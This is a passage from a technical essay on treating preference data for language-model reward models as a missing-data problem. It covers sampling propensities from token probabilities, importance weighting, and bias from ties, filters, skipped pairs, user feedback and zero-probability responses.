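Language tests provide the nearest published parallel. Jewsbury and Nydick (2026), in *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration*, study adaptive tests in which a person's answers to established questions determine which trial questions that person gets. An analyst who looks only at the trial answers has nonignorable missing data, because a high success rate may reflect an easy question or strong test-takers. Including the answers to the established questions makes the data MAR. Leaving them out can bias the estimates even for questions that people did answer, because those answers determined who saw which question. Preference data would have the same problem if a company used earlier judgements to decide which raters saw which responses and then deleted those judgements.

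Whether the lost case counts as MNAR depends on what the table includes. Galati (2019), in *What is meant by P(R | Yobs)?*, explains that data are MAR if the probability of the observed pattern of blanks stays the same however the blanks are filled. If the table has cells for the other company's judgements, that probability changes with how they are filled, so the data are MNAR. For example, if all five raters had approved of D, the policy would have kept it, and D's absence would have been much less likely.

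Suppose instead that the table covers only the new judgements and treats approval rates as fixed, unknown parameters. Each blank is then MAR given the text, but the parameters that govern the judgements also govern the selection, and Rubin's theorem requires the two sets of parameters to be distinct. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) notes that MAR and ignorability are equivalent when the parameters are distinct and the model meets a further technical condition. Without distinct parameters, a mechanism can be MAR without being ignorable. Under either description, the developer loses information by leaving out the selection.

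None of these statistical papers discusses language models. The claim that a lost round of preference training turns absences into evidence is inferred from the factorisation, and it assumes that the two companies' raters have similar tastes. If they do not, D's absence mainly reflects what the first company's raters disliked. A response may also be absent for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement, such as the original model never producing it or a top-p cutoff removing it. *From Kriging to Spatial AI* warns of the same difficulty in its own field, where preferential sampling, omitted variables and a wrong model can all produce similar patterns, and recommends checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

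Even a developer who has kept every judgement it ever collected is missing some evidence. Chipeta and Diggle's proof requires that the first sites be chosen independently of what the survey measures, which here means that P(T1) must not depend on θ. The first policy does not quite meet this condition, because it learned from text that people chose to write and often from example answers meant to please a reader. The absence of gibberish from its responses is therefore some evidence that people do not want gibberish. This evidence is probably too weak to matter for choosing between two fluent explanations of gluten once raters have compared a few such pairs.

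## What token probabilities reveal about selection

Recommender researchers usually have to estimate propensities, as Marlin and colleagues did with ratings of randomly chosen songs. Developers who sample from their own language model can often calculate them, because the model assigns a probability to every token it might produce. The data are missing at random (MAR) whether or not developers calculate the propensities, but they can use the propensities to work out how likely they were to miss a particular response, even one the model never gave.

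### From tokens to responses and pairs

At each step, a language model takes the prompt x and the tokens so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) × π(y2 | x, y1) × … × π(stop | x, y)

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of a completion's tokens, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the product is the probability that a response begins with these tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and the model then stops with probability 0.25, the response has a probability of 0.09.

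A developer with the model's weights can compute the probability of each token in any text, including a response that the model has never sampled or one that a person wrote.

Write p for the probability of a response. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and K independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

A response with a probability of 1% needs 69 draws for an even chance of appearing and 299 for a 95% chance. If a response's probability p is much smaller than 1/K, its chance of appearing in K draws is close to K × p, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the chance.

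If raters rank all K responses to a prompt, the propensity of the pair A and B is the chance that both appear:

1 − (1 − pA)^K − (1 − pB)^K + (1 − pA − pB)^K

The two middle terms subtract the cases in which A is missing and those in which B is missing. Both terms subtract the cases in which neither appears, so the last term adds those back once. With probabilities of 1% and 2% and eight draws, the propensity is 1.0%. If the developers instead send raters two of the eight responses at random, it falls to 0.04%, the same as for two fresh draws.

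### What an exact figure requires

These formulas are exact only if the developers know precisely how the software drew the responses. They need to know the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's prompt), the temperature, any truncation of unlikely tokens, the mix of models, and every filter that responses passed through before reaching raters. Small errors in the settings matter because their effects multiply over the length of a response.

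If a model repeatedly chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the likelier token's probability to 88%. The probability of a response that takes the likelier token 200 times in a row then rises by a factor of about a hundred million. A log of token probabilities is therefore of little use unless it also records whether they include the effect of temperature. One project can easily involve several temperatures. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) generated the pairs for their reward model at a temperature of 1.0, trained the policy on responses drawn at 0.7, and evaluated it at 0.01.

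Truncation makes some responses impossible and raises the probability of the rest, because the software redistributes the discarded probability among the tokens it keeps. If top-p keeps exactly 95% at every step, a 200-token response that remains possible is about 28,500 times as probable as it would be without truncation.

When responses come from several models, the developers have to compute each response's probability under every model, including those that did not write it. If two models each write half the responses, the probability of a response is the average of its probabilities under the two models. The probability of a pair also depends on how the software chose the models. Suppose the first model gives A a probability of 10% and never produces B, while the second gives B 10% and never produces A. Raters never see A against B if the software picks one model per pair, but they see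 that comparison in 0.5% of pairs if it picks a model separately for each response.

A filter applied before rating changes a response's propensity to be observed, even if the token probabilities are exact. If the model samples response A with probability p and the filter removes half of all copies of A, raters see A from a single draw with probability p/2.

### Who can calculate it

A company that labels its own model's responses can keep all these records. Anyone can rescore responses from a model with public weights, as long as they know the settings. With a closed model, outsiders depend on what the provider discloses.

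OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the response, along with up to 20 alternatives at each position. That can be enough to score the response the model gave, but it is generally not enough to score a different one, because the option covers nothing past the first token where the two responses differ.

Many newer models do not offer even this. OpenAI warns that support for its options varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On OpenAI's user forum, a post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

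Anthropic discloses less in at least one of its interfaces. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests that set the temperature or top-p. They also state that some Claude models watermark their text, and that text from one of them might lack the watermark if the user changes either setting. This suggests that the watermark affects how the software draws tokens. If it does, it also belongs on the list of things to record.

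Reasoning models pose a problem even for the companies that own them. The probability of each token in the answer depends on the reasoning z that came before it, so multiplying those probabilities gives the chance of the answer after that particular reasoning. The overall chance of the answer adds up every reasoning text the model might have written:

π(y | x) = sum over z of π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

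Suppose half of the possible reasoning texts end in a plan to be brief, after which response A has a probability of 2%, and the other half end in a plan to be thorough, after which A is practically impossible. A's true probability is 1%, but a developer working from a single reasoning text would get either 2% or almost nothing. Nobody can list all the reasoning texts, so the developer can only estimate A's probability by sampling them. Outsiders often cannot see the reasoning at all. Haiku 5.5 leaves it out of its responses unless the user asks for a summary.

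The models that generated older datasets may no longer be available. OpenAI's reference page lists shutdown dates of September 2024 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and March 2026 for the first dated version of GPT-4. If a dataset contains responses from those versions but no token probabilities, outsiders can no longer calculate the propensities. Repeating the original requests with the same random seed would not have been a reliable substitute, since OpenAI does not guarantee identical results and has deprecated the seed option.

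### When the exact figure is of little use

A 200-token response whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, which is high, has a probability of 0.8^200, or about 4 × 10^−20. The chance of drawing it in a million samples is about 4 × 10^−14. Nearly every long response is similarly improbable, whether good or bad, so a response's probability is little help in judging whether the data cover what matters.

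A response's probability is also very sensitive to things raters may not care about. If the average token probability is 0.8, a 100-token response has a probability of 2 × 10^−10, about five billion times that of a 200-token response. Lowering the average from 0.8 to 0.75 makes a 200-token response 400,000 times less probable, though a reader might not notice any difference in quality. If a developer divided each error by its propensity, as Schnabel and colleagues did for film ratings, a few long and oddly worded responses would outweigh all the others.

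Known propensities do let developers reweight reward model training, so that each judged pair counts according to how often a new policy would produce it. Ackermann and colleagues do this by multiplying each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = ( πnew(A | x) × πnew(B | x) ) / ( πgen(A | x) × πgen(B | x) )

Here πgen is the generating policy and πnew is the policy in training. The formula has no term for the rater's pick, because the chance of each pick depends only on the texts and cancels out. The weights therefore do not correct for MNAR data. They matter because a reward model that cannot match people's preferences everywhere will be most accurate on the pairs with the largest weights.

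Reweighting has a price, since a few pairs with very large weights can dominate the average. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would carry about the same information:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Suppose the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average weight is then e^(μ + s²/2), and the average squared weight is e^(2μ + 2s²). The effective fraction of the data is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight, which equals e^(−s²).

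| Standard deviation of the log weights | Effective fraction | Effective comparisons out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 77,880 |
| 1 | 37% | 36,788 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1,832 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 12 |

The log weight can have a standard deviation of 3 even when the two policies are not very different. A pair of 200-token responses contains 400 tokens. If the log of the ratio between the policies' probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.15 per token, and the tokens vary independently, the log weight has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √400 = 3. So a typical disagreement of about 15% per token is enough to reduce 100,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 12.

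A developer who computed the effective sample size from the actual weights would usually get a larger number. The squared weights that dominate the formula lie around six standard deviations above the mean, where only about one draw in a billion falls. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons will almost certainly contain none of them, so the recorded weights will look more even than the distribution they come from.

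In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues avoided the problem by raising each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 400 into 1.006 and so leaves the weights with little effect. They liken the result to a geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios, although for one of their 106-token responses that would mean a power of about 0.009. They used the full weights only in a toy example, where each "response" was a point on a plane and the reward model was too small to fit the true rewards everywhere. There, reweighting made the reward model accurate near the new policy, and the final policy was close to optimal.

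The language experiments also gave good results, but it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the weights. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained a billion-parameter model to summarise posts. Standard RLHF beat the reference summaries 63% of the time. The new method reached 71% with two rounds of reward model training and 74% with three, but it also measured the drift penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The new penalty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement with three rounds in that comparison.

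The method also needs the generating policy's probability for every response in the training data, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation. An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization, weights pairs by the new policy's probabilities alone. This would be correct only if the generating policy had given every response the same probability, but Ackermann and colleagues consider it reasonable when that policy is unavailable.

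### The probability of a kind of response

For learning that raters prefer a short, plain explanation of gluten, the propensity that matters is the chance of getting some explanation of that kind, whatever its wording. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) argues along the same lines that probability belongs to concepts and not to strings. In theory, the probability of a kind of response c is the sum over all the strings that belong to it:

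P(c | x) = sum over y in c of π(y | x)

A kind of response can be far more probable than any single wording of it. If 2.5 × 10^18 wordings of the gluten explanation each have a probability of 4 × 10^−20, together they have a probability of 10%. Eight draws would then have a 57% chance of including at least one such explanation, but only a 3 × 10^−19 chance of including a particular wording.

Researchers usually group responses by meaning. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) treats "means the same as" as an equivalence relation, which sorts all possible texts into separate classes. This is an idealisation, because a series of small rewordings that each seem to preserve the meaning can end in a text that means something quite different. Meaning is also not always the right basis for grouping preference data. In the bread example, the rater may have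 picked two plain sentences over four paragraphs because they were shorter, even if both gave the same explanation. A suitable grouping must meet Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's latent sufficiency condition, so it must separate responses by length if raters care about length.

Developers can estimate how often a policy gives common kinds of response by sampling many responses, sorting them by kind and counting. Some responses will fit none of the kinds on the list, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls their total probability "unexpressed mass". A large unexpressed mass would mean that the list omits things the policy often does.

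Counting requires many samples when the kind of response is rare. Its relative error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of samples and p is the probability being estimated, so estimating a probability of 10^−5 to within about 10% takes ten million samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) try to get more from each sample in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by directing more effort towards incomplete responses that look promising.

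The method starts many responses at once and gives each an equal share of a total weight of 1. The model extends every response by a few tokens, and the software sorts the unfinished texts into groups. It then copies some texts and drops others until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished stories look harmless and two look as if they might turn toxic. After this step there are 50 of each, and each harmless-looking story has a weight of 0.0196, while each potentially toxic one has a weight of 0.0004. The process repeats until the stories are complete. The estimated probability of a toxic story is the total weight of those that turned toxic. Because the groups keep their total weights and the original model writes every token, this estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, although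 a bad grouping makes it noisier.

In one test, a small model continued the opening of a children's story, and a separate classifier decided which continuations were toxic. Plain sampling of 1,048,576 continuations gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^−5 for a toxic continuation. One of the better versions of the new method used 14,336 samples per run and averaged 1.25 × 10^−5 over 40 runs. This version grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later.

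The agreement to within 1% is partly luck. The reference figure corresponds to only 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The new method's runs varied by ±2.07 × 10^−5, more than the quantity they were estimating, so the average of 40 runs is uncertain by about 26%. Liu and colleagues estimate that the method is about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that grouped stories by toxicity score throughout gave an estimate 50% too high and was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because the opening words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

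Even so, the method can establish the order of magnitude, which is often all a developer needs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked at most 297,000 responses. If a kind of response had a probability of 10^−5 for every prompt, they would have seen about three examples, and the difference between two and four would matter little in practice.

A developer can also reuse the samples after changing which kind of response to target. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the target about six and a half times as probable. Their method was off by 1.2% when it used activations early on and switched to the toxicity score at the same point as before. Two rival methods, which sample from a distribution tuned to the original target, were off by about 60%. Such reuse is useful for preference data because developers rarely know in advance which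 differences between responses raters will care about.

The best estimator also depends on which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study a narrower problem, estimating the probability that a small model ranks a particular token first on a random input. Their estimator generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. An older one that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Underestimates are much worse when dividing by a propensity, because an estimate that is ten times too low makes the weight ten times too large, and an estimate of zero makes it infinite.

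## When raters, filters and users decide what gets judged

Even a developer who knows every token probability may not know why a judgement is missing, because people also influence which responses get judged. The derivation that unsampled responses are MAR assumed that raters judge every pair the software draws. Paid annotation comes close to meeting this assumption, which is its second main difference from film ratings. Viewers choose which films to watch and rate, but paid raters are given a prompt and candidate responses and cannot swap them for others.

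*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The prompts came from other people's conversations with chatbots. Two of 17 language models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, judged the pair. How much an annotator would have liked or disliked a response had no effect on whether it was included in the pair.

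Someone's opinion can still affect the selection at several points. At each one, the missing judgements are MAR if selection does not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the judgement.

### Ties

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 36 pick A, 24 pick B and 40 call it a tie. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so developers often drop them, which gives A a win rate of 36/60, or 60%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the rate is (36 + 20)/100, or 56%. The score gap between A and B is 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

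If the table of judgements can include "tie" as an entry, dropping ties clearly makes the data MNAR, because whether a record is kept depends only on the judgement. A developer who still has the tied records can fix this by restoring them.

If the table records only picks, the 40 ties become blanks, and the analyst has to guess what those raters would have picked if forced. Dropping the ties amounts to assuming they would have split 60–40, like the raters who did pick. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response amounts to assuming a 50–50 split. Without any assumption about the ties, A's share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%.

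*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a version of the Bradley–Terry model with ties to reward learning. In one standard version, raters name a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold c:

P(A wins) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − c )

P(B wins) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) − c )

All other outcomes are ties. The 36 votes for A and 24 for B fit a score gap of 0.29 and a threshold of 0.86. Under this model, a forced choice would favour A 57% of the time, and the 40 undecided raters would split about 53–47. Of the raters who would have picked B, 44% call a tie, against 37% of those who would have picked A. Whether a pick is missing therefore depends on what the pick would have been, even when both texts are recorded, so the missing picks are MNAR, though only mildly.

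Ties are more common in close contests. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' responses to their own prompts. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within ten percentage points of 50%. Dropping ties also made close contests look less close. At the tenth percentile, the better model's win rate was 13.3 points above 50% with ties dropped and 10.5 points above with each tie counted as half a vote for each model.

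*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompt predict ties better than the similarity of the two models' ratings does. To the extent that ties depend on the prompt, dropping them only makes certain kinds of prompt rarer in the data, and an analyst can correct for this because the prompts are recorded. This correction does not remove the bias that depends on which way the undecided raters were leaning.

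Some ties come from a fixed rule rather than a rater's opinion. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used such a rule to compare 3,600 pairs of responses. The rule first checked whether each response was right to attempt or decline an answer. If the question was answerable, it then compared faithfulness, correctness and completeness. Only 1,220 pairs had a winner. The other two-thirds were dropped as ties, but anyone with the rule and the information it used can restore them.

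### Disagreements and skipped pairs

Developers also discard pairs on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports that three annotators labelled each item in a test set for reward models, and the team discarded 15% of the items because the annotators' preferences conflicted. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the developers dropped any pair that an annotator had marked "neither response is valid", and any pair on which even the three closest annotations differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3.

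Such rules can exaggerate preferences. Suppose 70% of raters would pick A, and a developer keeps the pair only if all three raters agree. All three pick A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027, so A wins 93% of the time among the pairs kept. The score gap triples, from 0.85 to 2.54. If the developer applies the rule to every pair, the ranking of responses stays the same, but the scores spread three times as wide. The same KL penalty is then only a third as strong relative to the reward. The HelpSteer3 rule is much milder because it allows small disagreements.

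Skipping is harder to correct. Frauen and colleagues suggested that annotators may avoid long or difficult examples. If skipping depended only on length, the missing judgements would be MAR, because length can be measured from the text. But people who dislike long responses are probably also more likely to skip them. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would pick a short response A and 40 would pick a long response B. Half of the first group skip the pair to avoid reading B, as do a tenth of the second group. That leaves 30 votes for A and 36 for B, so A's share falls from 60% to 45%.

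Keeping the full text does not help here, since all 100 raters saw the same two responses. Recording who skipped might help, if the impatient raters' other picks show that they prefer short responses.

### Filters between the model and the rater

Some responses never reach a rater because a filter removes them first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used automated and manual methods to exclude tasks whose prompts or responses contained profanity, illegal content, stereotypes or personal information, among other things.

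If an automated filter reads only the text, the missing rating is still MAR, because the filter removes a given response whether or not the rater would have liked it. The removed response's propensity is zero, however. The developer should keep both the filter's rule and its inputs, because the text alone doesn't explain the removal if the filter also uses other information, such as complaints from earlier users.

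With manual filtering, a reviewer judges the response without recording why they kept or removed it. This alone does not make the missing judgement MNAR. If the reviewer and the rater are different people who judge independently, the removal of a particular text is unrelated to whether this rater would have liked it more or less than other raters. The removal is still evidence of how much people in general like the text, since reviewers and raters have similar tastes. The developer is in much the same position as one who samples from another company's model without its preference data. If the same person both removes and rates responses, a passing mood could affect both decisions, and the missing judgement would be MNAR even for a single text.

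Suppose 200 responses look equally good to a reward model, but half contain an error that any person would notice. Raters would approve of only the 100 correct responses. A reviewer removes 80 of the faulty responses and, by mistake, 10 of the correct ones. Raters then see 90 correct responses and 20 faulty ones, and approve of 82%. The reward model learns to predict 82% approval for responses of this kind, but during reinforcement learning no reviewer screens what the policy produces, and the true rate is 50%.

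The error is visible in the text, so a reward model that can detect it could avoid the mistake. The developer could also prevent the mistake by keeping the removed responses and having raters judge a random sample of them.

### Raters who write their own prompts

On Chatbot Arena and in ordinary chat products, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. The rater does not pick the responses, but the prompt influences which ones the model gives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts shows how this can bias the data.

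Suppose experts make up 10% of raters and prefer a jargon-heavy response to a plain one 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If all raters judged the pair, the jargon-heavy response would win 35% of comparisons (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3). But if experts write 90% of the niche medical prompts, it wins 75% of the comparisons on those prompts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). The missing judgements are mostly from non-experts, who like jargon less. If nobody records who is an expert, the data are MNAR, because expertise affects both who judges the responses and which one they prefer.

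Recording raters' expertise or assigning prompts to raters at random would recover the 35%, but neither is always needed. If the finished model's users also write their own prompts, most readers of its niche medical answers will be experts, so 75% is the relevant figure. The reward model does harm when it applies the experts' preference for jargon to a worried parent's question about a cough.

Recording the characteristic is not enough if some combinations never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, with different prompts in each. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each part using the other part's criterion, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how closely the type of prompt matched the rater's objective.

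When the rater's objective and the type of prompt matched perfectly in training, all three reward models were just under 55% accurate on mismatched combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Each model had information about the rater's objective, but none was trained on mismatched combinations, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt meant to provoke harm, which is a failure of positivity. All three became more accurate on these combinations as the training data became more mixed.

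Paid annotation can have a milder form of the same problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues hired one company to annotate general, science and coding prompts and another to annotate prompts in languages other than English. The first company's labels peak near "better" for one response or the other, while the second's cluster around "about equal". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may be easier. We can't separate these explanations from this dataset because the two companies labeled different kinds of prompts.

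### Users who choose whether to react

Feedback from ordinary users is the closest parallel to volunteered song ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, class thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on chatbot responses as MNAR because dissatisfied users are more likely to vote. Suppose 1,000 responses, each to a different user, receive 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Each row of this table would produce exactly those counts:

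| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | 12% |
| 75% | 4% | 24% |

The counts alone can't show which row is true. There are two observed rates and three unknowns, and more votes would not change that.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such votes using a dataset in which scores from GPT-4 stood in for satisfaction. The true satisfaction rate was 62%, but only 26% of the votes were positive. Their best method estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It needed outside estimates of how often satisfied users vote and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Versions without those estimates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. The outside estimate for satisfied users was centred on 7%, the midpoint of the range the simulation used, so an operator with a less accurate estimate should expect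 a larger error.

Copying gives even less information than voting because it has no equivalent of a downvote. In ImplicitRM, a method for learning from signs of approval, Wang, Yang and colleagues assume that a user copies a response only if the user likes it and is "active", meaning inclined to act on that opinion. A "passive" user copies nothing, so a response may go uncopied because the user disliked it, was passive, or both.

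Data on which responses users copy are not missing at random. Users sometimes copy responses they like but never copy ones they dislike, so the absence of a copy depends on the user's opinion, even among responses with the same text.

ImplicitRM adds two small neural networks to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. One network estimates y, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is active. The chance that a user liked an uncopied response is then

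P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Suppose y is 0.6. For a factual answer that users nearly always copy if they like it, t might be 0.9, and the formula gives 13%. For casual conversation, which people rarely copy, t might be 0.05, and the formula gives 59%. Training then treats the uncopied conversation as 59% liked and 41% disliked, instead of as disliked. The software updates both networks, recalculates these percentages and repeats. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the percentages are correct.

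Getting them correct is difficult because the data reveal only the copying rate for any given text, which is y × t. A rate of 30% fits y = 0.6 and t = 0.5, but also y = 0.5 and t = 0.6. The formulas for training the two networks are also symmetric, so they do not by themselves determine which network ends up measuring liking. As with thumbs up and thumbs down, the missing information must come from another source.

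The experiments simulated the copying using three existing datasets with explicit ratings. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts with scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues rated for the severity of any harm. The researchers split each dataset's ratings at the median into liked and disliked. The table gives R², roughly the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's predictions account for. The naive method treats every uncopied response as disliked, and the middle row shows the best of 14 other methods on each dataset.

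| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best other method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Propensity weighting, the correction Schnabel and colleagues used for film ratings, reached only 0.055 on HelpSteer, worse than the naive method. It still treated uncopied responses as disliked. One rival had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but ImplicitRM's advantage carried over to reinforcement learning. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with its scores gave safe responses to 93% of a set of harmful requests, as judged by another language model, compared with 84% when trained with the naive reward model and 91% with the best rival.

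These experiments used simulated users instead of real user logs. The simulated users were always active when they liked a response and active half the time when they did not. The researchers then hid the copies of some liked responses at random to set the overall rate. Whether a liked response kept its copy therefore did not depend on its text, as it does in the contrast between factual answers and casual conversation, so the simulation left out the difficulty that motivates the method. The simulation also made activity depend on liking, although the proof assumes that the two are independent given the text. The results are good evidence that developers should not treat every uncopied response as disliked, but much weaker evidence that ImplicitRM can learn which kinds of response people tend to copy.

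### Responses that exist but have no judgement

Ties, skipped pairs, discarded disagreements and missing user reactions all concern sampled responses that someone had the chance to judge, so the rater's or user's opinion could affect whether a judgement was recorded. When people write their own prompts, the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, and the missing judgements are those of people who never saw it.

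Filtered responses are harder to classify. The model sampled them, but if the developer deletes them without a log, the dataset looks the same as if the model had never produced them. A reviewer may therefore have read and rejected a response that seems unsampled, and only a record of the unfiltered samples would show this.

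## Responses with zero or negligible probability

If a judgement is missing at random (MAR), an analyst can estimate it from other raters' judgements of the same or similar responses, but MAR doesn't guarantee that such judgements exist.

The support of a policy, for a given prompt, is the set of responses it gives a probability above zero. Positivity is the condition that everything one wants to learn about had some chance of being observed, so whether it holds depends on what the developer wants to learn. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) defines this condition for a pair of policies. The generating policy has full support for a new policy if it gives a probability above zero to every response the new policy might produce. A developer who only wants to know how much people like the generating policy's own responses always has full support, but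 one who wants to train a different policy may not.

### What unlimited data leave open

In the four-response example, the approval rates of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the policy never produces D. Suppose raters judge a billion responses instead of 1,000. The developer then knows the first three rates almost exactly, but D's rate d could still be anything from 0 to 1. The plain average over all four is

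(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + d) / 4 = 0.45 + d/4

which lies somewhere between 0.45 and 0.70. The true figure, 0.475, is near the bottom of that range, but nothing in the data reveals this.

The width of the range equals the weight that the average gives to D, here a quarter. If a new policy would produce D only 1% of the time, the developer can estimate that policy's approval rate to within 0.01, so the missing data on D hardly matters. The developer can also narrow the range by making an assumption about D. If D is absent because earlier training removed unpopular responses, the developer might assume that D is no better than C, which puts the average between 0.45 and 0.525. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the policy was trained, because judgements of A, B and C provide no evidence for it.

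### How truncation creates zeros

Responses get a probability of exactly zero from steps that developers apply to a model's output, such as filtering or top-p truncation. Suppose a person writes a good answer of 200 tokens, and each token has an independent 2% chance of falling outside the set that top-p keeps. The chance that the model could produce this answer is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. If the chance per token were 0.1%, the chance for the whole answer would be about 82%.

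The independence assumption is a simplification. Unusual tokens tend to cluster, and once a text has established an unusual style, further tokens in that style become more likely.

Losing one wording does little harm if others of the same kind remain possible, as they surely do for a short explanation of gluten. Truncation removes a whole kind of response only when every version must contain an unlikely token. For example, an answer entirely in Latin has to begin with a Latin word. If top-p discards all Latin words at the first position, raters will never see such an answer, even if the model could have continued fluently after the first word.

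### A bad policy chosen despite unlimited data

Sachdeva and colleagues study systems that log their own choices, such as which product to recommend, and reuse the logs to find a better policy. The log contains a reward only for the action the system took. The standard method gives each logged reward an importance weight, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's, and averages the results. Without full support, this estimate has a bias with a simple form:

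bias = − average over prompts of [ sum over unsupported y of π(y | x) × δ(x, y) ]

Here π is the new policy and δ(x, y) is the mean reward of action y for prompt x. The estimate therefore omits the new policy's expected reward from unsupported actions, as though each had a reward of zero. For a policy that gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, the estimated approval rate converges to 0.45 instead of 0.475. The difference of 0.025 is D's probability times its approval rate.

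That error is small because D is a poor response and zero is the lowest possible approval rate. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible reward, so the method treats every unsupported action as perfect. Sachdeva and colleagues give the example of a good policy with an average reward of −0.1 and a bad one with −0.7, where the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions has a reward of −1, they contribute −0.6 to the bad policy's average. Reweighting omits that contribution, so the bad policy's estimated average is also −0.1, and the method may choose it. If the bad policy took unsupported actions slightly more often, it would look better than the good one. More data would not help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

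Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If a developer gave unsupported responses a score of zero, adding a constant to all the other scores could move those responses to the top or bottom of the ranking. Reward models don't have this particular problem, because they extrapolate a score for any text they receive.

### Three remedies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from such data, and each has a counterpart in how developers use reward models.

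**Forbidding unsupported actions** sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Best-of-N sampling has the same effect in language models. It draws N responses from a reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, so it can never return a response the reference policy could not generate. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least γ. Then (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) candidates are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, this is 300 candidates when γ is 1% and three million when γ is one in a million. If γ is zero, no number is enough. The reward model must also give a good response the highest score.

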